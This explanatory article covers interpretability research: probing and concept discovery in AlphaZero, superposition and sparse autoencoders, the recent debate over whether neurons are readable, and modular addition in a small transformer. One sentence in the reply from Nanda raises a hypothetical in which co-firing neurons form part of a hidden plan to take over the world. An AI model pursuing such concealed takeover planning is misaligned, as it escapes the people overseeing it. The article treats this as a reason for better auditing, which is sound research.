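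### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined how far its network had learned concepts that chess players already use. They used a method called probing, training small separate models to predict known concepts from the network's activations.

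The concept has to be something a computer can calculate, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. The researchers run many positions through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then look for a set of weights that turns those activations into the right answer:

probe's answer = w₁ × (activation 1) + w₂ × (activation 2) + … + a constant

The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe also gives right answers on positions it was not trained on, the layer holds information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract.

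Probing can distinguish the two small networks that compute "exclusive or", even though they always give the same output. In the network that counts switches, a probe for "both switches are on" only has to copy unit B. No probe can succeed in the network that compares the switches, because both hidden units are at zero whether the switches are both on or both off.

McGrath and colleagues trained probes for 116 concepts of their own and for the parts of the chess engine Stockfish 8's scoring formula, which expresses many standard human concepts. They trained these probes at every layer and at many points in the network's million-step training run, mostly using 100,000 positions from human games for training and 30,000 for testing. A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing, for instance when the answer is easy to read from the board, so they compared each result with probes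 on the raw input and on the untrained network.

Many of the concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became readable. Accuracy usually rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then stayed level. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes these concepts early on, and that the later blocks either select moves or compute something outside their list.

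Some of the agreement faded with further training. After 100,000 steps, Stockfish's count of material (the value of the pieces on the board) became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict at first, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe predicted a much higher score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, while the network's activations seem to already reflect the capture.

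The main objection to probing is that a network need not use the information a probe can read. If the switch-counting network had a third hidden unit, C = max(0, x₁), with an output weight of zero, a probe on C could tell perfectly whether the first switch was on, yet C would never affect the result. McGrath and colleagues accept that their method shows correlation, not causation. They also took their board positions from human games, so a concept that matches the human one in ordinary play but differs elsewhere, as KataGo's rule for life and death did, could pass the test.

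One way to answer the objection is to change the activations and see whether the moves change. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this using chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 puzzles per theme. They found the pattern of activations associated with each theme, added a little of that pattern to the network's activations, and counted how many of the theme's puzzles the network then solved. The network solved more, and the gain was largest for the patterns that had identified their theme most reliably. This is fairly good evidence that the network can use those patterns to choose a move. But the themes were human concepts, labelled by people.

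### Extracting concepts that nobody has named

Probing cannot find a concept that nobody has defined. Schut and colleagues mainly aimed to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to people. They published a journal version of the study in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains nothing irrelevant and that one player can teach another to help with a task. They include both entirely new ideas and new ways of reasoning with familiar ones. They exclude any strength that comes from computing power alone, because it can't be taught. They also assume that the network represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each activation in a layer. To score a position for that concept, they multiply each activation by its number and add the products.

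To find the vectors, they started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. This steered them toward what the program had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and several rejected ones. If the program chooses a line because it achieves something, such as more active pieces, that line should score higher on the corresponding concept than a rejected line at every step. If the aim is to prevent something, the chosen line should score lower. Among all the vectors that meet this condition, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which pushes most of the entries to zero.

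Here is an invented case with three activations and two steps:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Schut and colleagues state the condition as "at least as high", which a vector of zeros would satisfy, so a working version has to rule that out. If the preferred line must score higher by at least 1, the smallest solution is (0, 1, 0). With this vector, the preferred line scores 1.0 higher at the first step and 1.3 higher at the second, and the concept is whatever unit 2 responds to. Finding the vector is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, which is not guaranteed when training a neural network.

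Schut and colleagues searched two layers of AlphaZero, each with 16,384 activations. With lines ten steps deep, a starting position supplies at most about 50 comparisons. With so many numbers to adjust and so few comparisons to satisfy, some vector will nearly always fit, even if no single idea lay behind the program's choice. Finding a vector is therefore weak evidence of a concept. The researchers expected many of their vectors to apply to only one position or to represent concepts people already had, and they used two filters to remove these.

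One filter tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. Schut and colleagues trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts they show, the student improved much more with the concept's examples than with random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

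The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then measured how closely they could rebuild each concept's vector from the activations in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

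The word "novel" overstates what the second filter measures. The filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, and it represents the human games only through AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but seldom get to play it. The overall difference between the two sets of games is also modest. In the earlier of the two layers searched, the human games varied along 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's along 8,269, about 5% more.

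### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three of them had ratings between 2700 and 2800. The choice of such strong players follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, which contains the things a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. AlphaZero's chess concepts are more likely to fall in that zone for a world champion than for a club player.

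Each player first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and part of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives the scores as percentages and does not link them to names. The puzzle counts below are calculated from those percentages, assuming each stage had the same number of puzzles.

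| Player | Before | After | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One of the more successful lessons taught plans that improve a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that let AlphaZero give up its queen for two lesser pieces four moves later and still have the better position. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses with a bishop, but Schut and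 colleagues suggest that the planned queen sacrifice may be new.

Another lesson, on playing for space while behind in material, failed. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in one afterwards. In the later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected the correct pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed after that reply. Schut and colleagues concede that the player had probably not learned the concept and suggest that it may need more examples or be inherently difficult.

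In some positions, AlphaZero and the grandmasters chose differently for reasons other than knowledge. In one endgame, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other risk-free moves would have given a human opponent the chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so it didn't favour one drawing move over another. Elsewhere, AlphaZero allowed an attack on its king because it had calculated a precise defence. A player who fully understands such a plan can still be right to avoid it, because they could not count on finding the defence during a game.

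### What the scores can support

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The sample is small, but other explanations for the improvement are more worrying than luck. If each puzzle were an independent trial, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

A larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players may have improved because they had warmed up or because the second set of puzzles was easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general tendency to favor space and active pieces over material, which would help them guess its moves in many positions without learning any particular concept. The student network did have a proper comparison, which was training on random positions. In a similar test for people,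 researchers would show some players AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions and swap the two sets of puzzles for half of the participants.

The scoring may also have understated how much the players learned. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong. At least one participant, Kramnik, had a head start because he had co-authored the earlier probing study. Because the players studied different concepts, the results cannot show whether one concept is easier to learn than another.

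Even if the players really improved, it would be unclear what they had learned, because they could match AlphaZero's moves more often without reasoning as its network does. Their comments suggest some understanding that they could put into words. One player correctly explained that the bishop move was clever because it provoked the pawn. But nobody gave the concepts exact names. The journal version describes one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warns that such labels oversimplify. Schut and colleagues also linked the new concepts to established ones. The concept in the successful lesson was closely related to space and to recapturing pieces, so it looks more like a new combination of familiar ideas than a wholly foreign one.

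The study also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it only tested concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. That test removed 97.6% of the vectors, but this figure doesn't measure how much is beyond human reach. Many of those vectors were probably accidents of a single position, and a grandmaster might understand a concept that a weaker network could not learn. At most, the experiment supports the conclusion that very strong players can probably learn some of what AlphaZero learned without human help.

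### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that physicists will probably soon have computer solutions they can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. His remarks come from "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* that MIT Technology Review published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the excerpt.

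In at least one reported case, an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, and nobody understands why it works, according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*. But AI models that do well in physics don't always produce solutions like this. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them and pointed out subtle errors in some of the official answers. The physicists accepted the corrections, so they could evidently follow this work once they saw it.

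Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of both AlphaZero studies, is more hopeful. Quanta Magazine (2019) described her aim as building AI software that could explain itself to anyone. By then, she had shown that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. According to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the excerpt, she went through a crisis over this and decided to pass on at least part of a network's knowledge instead of describing the whole network. The grandmaster experiment is her main evidence that this can work. Hall and Vold similarly argue that people should treat AI as a teacher of new ways to think as well as a tool.

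According to Vzglyad, Kim herself raises two doubts about applying the method to science. Science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, and scientists would hardly be satisfied with a skill they could not explain to their colleagues. Unlike a grandmaster, who only needs to find the right move, a physicist who correctly guesses that a detector will work still has to explain why.

Krenn's worry also covers cases that Kim's method may not reach, because researchers using her method have to find a concept inside a network before they can try to teach it. If a computer reaches a detector design by trying and adjusting a great many arrangements, the machine may contain no concept to extract, and physicists would have to study the design itself, as they would an unfamiliar natural object. They could still borrow the form of the chess experiment by predicting, before running a simulation,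 how removing a mirror or weakening a laser would change the detector's sensitivity. They could then check whether studying earlier examples had improved their predictions.

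## Why single neurons are hard to read

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2014, has a unit that fires (becomes strongly active) for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this unit as part of a unit-by-unit study of the network. The researchers could make sense of many other units by tracing how the network combines curves to detect circles, or eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog's head. But the unit for cats and cars is hard to interpret because no everyday concept covers cats' faces, car fronts and little else.

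A unit like this, which responds to several things that look unrelated to people, is called a polysemantic neuron. Such units undermine the simplest plan for explaining a network, which is to label every unit and then trace how the units affect one another. If the cat and car unit excites a later unit, its label does not show whether the photograph contained a cat or a car. The same problem may make it hard to work out what the channels behind KataGo's fault compute.

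Researchers disagree about why units behave this way. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features into the same units to save room. Since October 2026, one of the people who described the cat and car unit has argued that the things a unit responds to are usually related, and that people failed to see the connection.

### How features can share units

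Under superposition, a network represents each feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across several units, and the patterns of different features overlap.

Take a network with only two units and three features to store: cat faces, car fronts and snail shells. It can place them 120 degrees apart, like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
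| Cat face | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Snail shell | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To store a photograph, the network adds up the rows of the features that are present. To check for a feature, it multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero. Multiplying and adding two rows in the same way gives their overlap, which is 1 for a row with itself and −0.5 for any two different rows.

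A photograph of a cat produces the activations (1, 0). The three checks, for cat, car and snail, give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Cutting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. A photograph of a cat on a car produces (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the cat and the car each come out at half their true value. If the photograph also contains a snail, the three rows add up to zero and every check gives zero.

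Whether the overlap is worth these errors depends on how often features coincide. If each one appears in 5% of photographs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of photographs. The average squared error is then about 0.004. A network that gave cats and cars a unit each would have no room for snails, and even with the best constant guess about them, its error would be 0.0475, or twelve times as large. The advantage disappears when each feature appears in a third of photographs. At one half, overlapping more than doubles the error, from 0.25 to 0.56. Superposition therefore pays only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

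Unit 1 rises for cats and falls equally for cars and snails, which makes little sense as a category when the unit is read alone. Adding features makes the problem worse. Five evenly spaced features fit into the same two units, but neighbours then overlap by +0.31. The cut at zero does not remove this overlap, so the network needs a negative bias to subtract it.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that gradient descent arrives at arrangements like these on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it, using the same method as above with an added bias. One experiment had 20 features and five units. Each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and the team controlled how often it was zero. Errors on each feature counted 0.7 times as much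 as errors on the one before, so earlier features mattered more in training.

When every feature was always present, the networks stored the five most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks stored more than five. The less important ones began to overlap first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and more complicated arrangements followed. A version without the cut at zero never stored more than five. The pattern was much the same with 80 features and 20 units. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can perform a simple calculation, taking absolute values, on overlapping features.

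These experiments show that superposition can happen and give a convincing reason why it would, but they do not show that it explains the cat and car unit. The team built the features into the data and chose how sparse they were, whereas nobody has a list of the features in real photographs or text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

"Toy Models of Superposition" does not settle on a firm definition of a feature. It considers three and works with roughly this one, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. This definition assumes that neurons become cleaner once a network is large enough. It also gives no way to tell whether a unit in a current network stores one broad feature or two narrow ones, which is the question behind much of the present dispute.

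### Untangling the features with a second network

If a network does store features as overlapping directions, a researcher has to work out the directions from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to turn the first network's activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the activations from that list. In its basic form its training loss is

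loss = squared rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature values)

where λ is a number that sets how strongly training discourages long descriptions.

In the example, the autoencoder would receive only unlabelled pairs of numbers. It could describe a car's (−0.5, 0.87) with two features along the units' own axes, at values of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. It could instead use one feature that points straight at (−0.5, 0.87), for a total of 1. The single feature has the lower penalty, which is how the method can find the directions the network uses.

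Autoencoders have found many interpretable features in real networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained them on five billion activations from the early layers of InceptionV1 and found more curve detectors, filling gaps in the set that earlier researchers had found among single neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and had a rater score, out of 14, how well the neurons and the autoencoder's features could be described. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

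In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. As Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts, amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge where it was irrelevant. This result is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects the output. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that mapping features did not explain all of the model's calculations.

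The method can also produce features that the network doesn't have. If the autoencoder in the example has room for a fourth feature, it could learn a single "cat and car" feature that points at (0.5, 0.87). The correct description of a photograph with a cat and a car is cat 1 plus car 1, for a total of 2. The combined feature reduces that total to 1, so training will favour it if such photographs are common enough. In language models, researchers who enlarge an autoencoder commonly see one feature split into several narrower ones. The list of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size that the researcher chose.

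Other evidence from the last two years is discouraging. Autoencoders produce readable features even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This may be because the input text already has a sparse structure, which a random network passes on. The usual summary scores often fail to show whether a feature reflects learned computation. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes, of the kind used on AlphaZero, detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and the team scaled back its work on autoencoders.

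The assumption that features are straight directions may also be wrong. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a model of a small car on a hill. When researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position of the car to another, the output was garbled at points along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place altogether. If a network represents position along a curve, an autoencoder would have to approximate the curve with many separate directions, which a reader could easily mistake for separate concepts.

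### The case that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who co-authored the 2020 study and now works at Goodfire, rejects much of this picture in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks group related things together and that no second principle packs unrelated things into the same unit.

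He began with the cat and car unit. He looked again at the images that excite it for something they might all show, and saw a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames and foxes' faces excite the unit, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell or the blunt face of a dobermann. The negative cases matter most because the V-shape reading predicts them, which a list of objects that excite the unit would not do.

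Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he now makes the smaller claim that the unit does detect cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. If the unit responds more strongly to cats and cars than to other things with an equally clear V, the shape explains why the unit groups the two but doesn't fully explain what it responds to.

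He also withdraws the 2020 study's evidence for superposition itself. In that study, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which the study interpreted as a way of hiding the car for later units to recover. Cammarata now says nothing was hidden, because no later unit uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit (a set of connected units that carries out one step of a computation) with the structure needed to provide such evidence.

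His most important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. He added newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, and kept the size and training data the same. He judges 99–100% of the last layer's units in the new version to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a real test of superposition. If unrelated features share units because a network lacks room, the smallest networks should mix them the most. He reports that they did not, and that their units instead covered broader categories. A small network had one unit for cars in general, while larger ones had units for many specific cars. The result depends, though, on who decided what was interpretable, because a person who expects to find a theme is more likely to find one.

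For language models he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows twigs. One neuron started with the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it mixed two unrelated things. In his newsletter discussion of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar case, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses were encoded in Base64, and once Cammarata decoded them and translated the Bengali, both turned out to involve "pr" too.

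Cammarata thinks people go wrong by expecting every neuron to correspond to a noun. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he suggests asking "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". The essay illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are manufactured in Italy. The example also unintentionally shows a danger of this approach, because a clever enough observer can find a connection between almost any five things. An interpretation formed after seeing the examples should therefore carry little weight until it predicts new ones.

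### What the percentages measure

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he has now used current AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

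Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model from Alibaba, give higher figures. Cammarata counts "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, because the two ends can respond to different things. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In sets he examined in more detail, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

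Mowshowitz objects to the many accounts that compare the 1.7% with the 90% as if interpretability had improved fifty-fold. The figures come from different models, one counts neurons while the other counts poles, and, more importantly, they measure different things. In the 2023 project, the language model GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions matched its real activations well enough. The recent audits test whether a neuron or pole has one main job, which a neuron can have even if nobody can predict its activations word by word. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the sense of righteousness someone feels when a bargain purchase outperforms the expensive alternative. A reader given a correct description of that neuron would still be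 unsure which words in a paragraph activate it.

The GPT-2 XL figures make a fairer comparison because they describe the same model, whose weights have not changed since 2023. The rise from 1.7% to 70% must therefore come from better tools and a different standard, though it is unclear how much comes from each. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The choice of what counts as "one meaning" could easily change the result by more.

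Cammarata concedes that the share depends on that choice. If an audit includes weak activations, it shows that a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to voyages in general and to steam engines. Other responses of the same neuron looked unrelated until he noticed that they often came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it only examined the preceding text. He warns against relying too heavily on any single score, and says he included a number because early readers felt lost without one.

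### Replies from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection is reasonable for the "do it yourself" neuron. Its history explains how its meanings came together, but a person using the finished network still has to know that the neuron responds both to a pair of letters and to a phrase that doesn't contain them.

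Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, a worry that would remain even if he accepted every label. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might, when it fires together with one for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. Head Topics also credits him with the point that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits, though other coverage attributes it to the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. The point is hard to dispute, since anyone can label the units in the two nine-number networks for "exclusive or" but still needs the weights between the units to see what either network computes.

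Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI staff, one of whom thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". They may be right, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

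### The technical paper and a test from another laboratory

On 10 November, Goodfire published the companion paper that the essay had promised, with details of the language-model work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay's main audit, so it is not simply a fuller account of the 90% figure.

In one experiment, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This is evidence against the idea that the model spreads each feature over many weakly active neurons. A few strongly active neurons could still represent a feature together, as the two units in the worked example do.

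The paper then examines how many functions a neuron has. It traces which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and groups the neuron's activity into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

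They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description | 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron recovered |
| Write new text that excites the neuron | stronger firing than anywhere in 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text |

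These results are much stronger evidence than a researcher's impression that a neuron makes sense, and they partly answer the objection that researchers are imagining the themes. But they test whether a description is accurate, and an accurate description can list two unrelated things. For example, "cats' faces and the fronts of cars" would do well at distinguishing images that excite the InceptionV1 unit from random ones.

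The evidence for one main job therefore depends on the modes, but Tigges and colleagues define a neuron by its role in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts that excite it as secondary. By that standard, the cat and car unit would have one job if the network used its output the same way in both cases. This definition is sensible for anyone who wants to follow a computation, but a neuron can meet it and still be polysemantic in the original sense, because a person would still see the things that excite it as unrelated.

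In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a similar view by studying neurons' outputs. In the models they studied, each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. A neuron whose list mixed two unrelated concepts would add both whenever it fired, but they found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it look arbitrary, but its effect is easy to describe. It adds "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper.

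The same work partly supports Nanda's concern. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. No single neuron contained the fact, but it was still readable because the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. It reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. If neurons already in the model can do this much, the case for training a second network to untangle them first is weaker than it looked in 2023.

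### What would decide between the two accounts

The evidence now favours Cammarata on how many neurons people can describe, at least when the neurons are strongly active. It is much less clear that he is right about why one neuron responds to several things. A neuron can appear to respond to only one thing at high activation even if there is some superposition elsewhere. Four kinds of experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than another audit would.

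One test would measure how easily judges find a common theme. Researchers could mix the examples that excite two unrelated neurons and present these mixtures among examples from real neurons, without saying which is which. If judges, human or AI, often find "one main job" in the mixtures, the 90% figure means little. If they almost never do, Nanda's complaint about loose definitions is much weaker. Tigges and colleagues include a baseline of random directions for a similar purpose, but a mixture of two real neurons would be harder to distinguish from a single neuron.

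Researchers could also test for superposition by looking for the errors it should cause. Superposition works only when features rarely appear together, which is why a cat and a car in one photograph each came out at half strength in the worked example. Researchers could look for neurons that respond to two apparently unrelated things, put both things into one input, and check whether later layers underestimate them. Superposition predicts this interference, but there is no particular reason to expect it if the two things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar.

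Cammarata's experiment with networks of different sizes is also worth repeating on language models, with judges who do not know each network's size. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller networks will more often mix unrelated concepts, while his account predicts that they will respond to broader concepts.

The last test is to look for the circuit that the 2020 study reported finding, in which a network spreads a feature over unrelated neurons and a later unit recombines it. A single clear case in a large model would refute the claim that networks never pack unrelated things together, though most neurons might still be readable. Failing to find one would prove less, because a search that labels neurons one at a time can easily miss a feature that exists only in their combination.

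## Whether a learned rule can be explained in full

Even if most neurons in a large network turn out to be readable, researchers still have to work out how they combine into a rule. They have come close to doing this completely for one kind of network, which performs modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach the modulus, much as the hours do on a clock. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually scored close to 100% on the rest. Judging by its layer sizes, the network had about 227,000 weights.

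### A network that adds angles

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°. The 10 is at 300° and the 5 is at 150°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, so 10 + 5 = 3. The network learned to add in much the same way, with 113 positions.

It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

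cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 300° are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 150° are (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas turn them into (0, 1), the coordinates of 90°. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score of c = cos(w × (a + b − c))

Here w is the angle of one step, which is 30° on the clock. The correct answer, 3, scores 1. The answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, directly opposite 3, scores −1.

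With 113 numbers on one circle, a step is only about 3.2°, so a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle, and adding up the scores. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the method with 55 + 71, which makes 126, or 13 after subtracting 113. If the five circles count equally, the scores for 13 and for two wrong answers are:

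| Circle | 13 | 14 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 13 and 21 lie in almost the same place, but on the second they are nearly opposite each other.

### How researchers checked the account

Any correct method of addition would produce the right answers, so Nanda and colleagues could not identify the network's method from its outputs alone. They looked for the circles in the weights and then altered the network to see whether it depended on them. They could rebuild the weights between the neurons and the output with an error under 0.55% using only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a single circle closely, and replacing their activations with values from a formula raised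 the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss a lot, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

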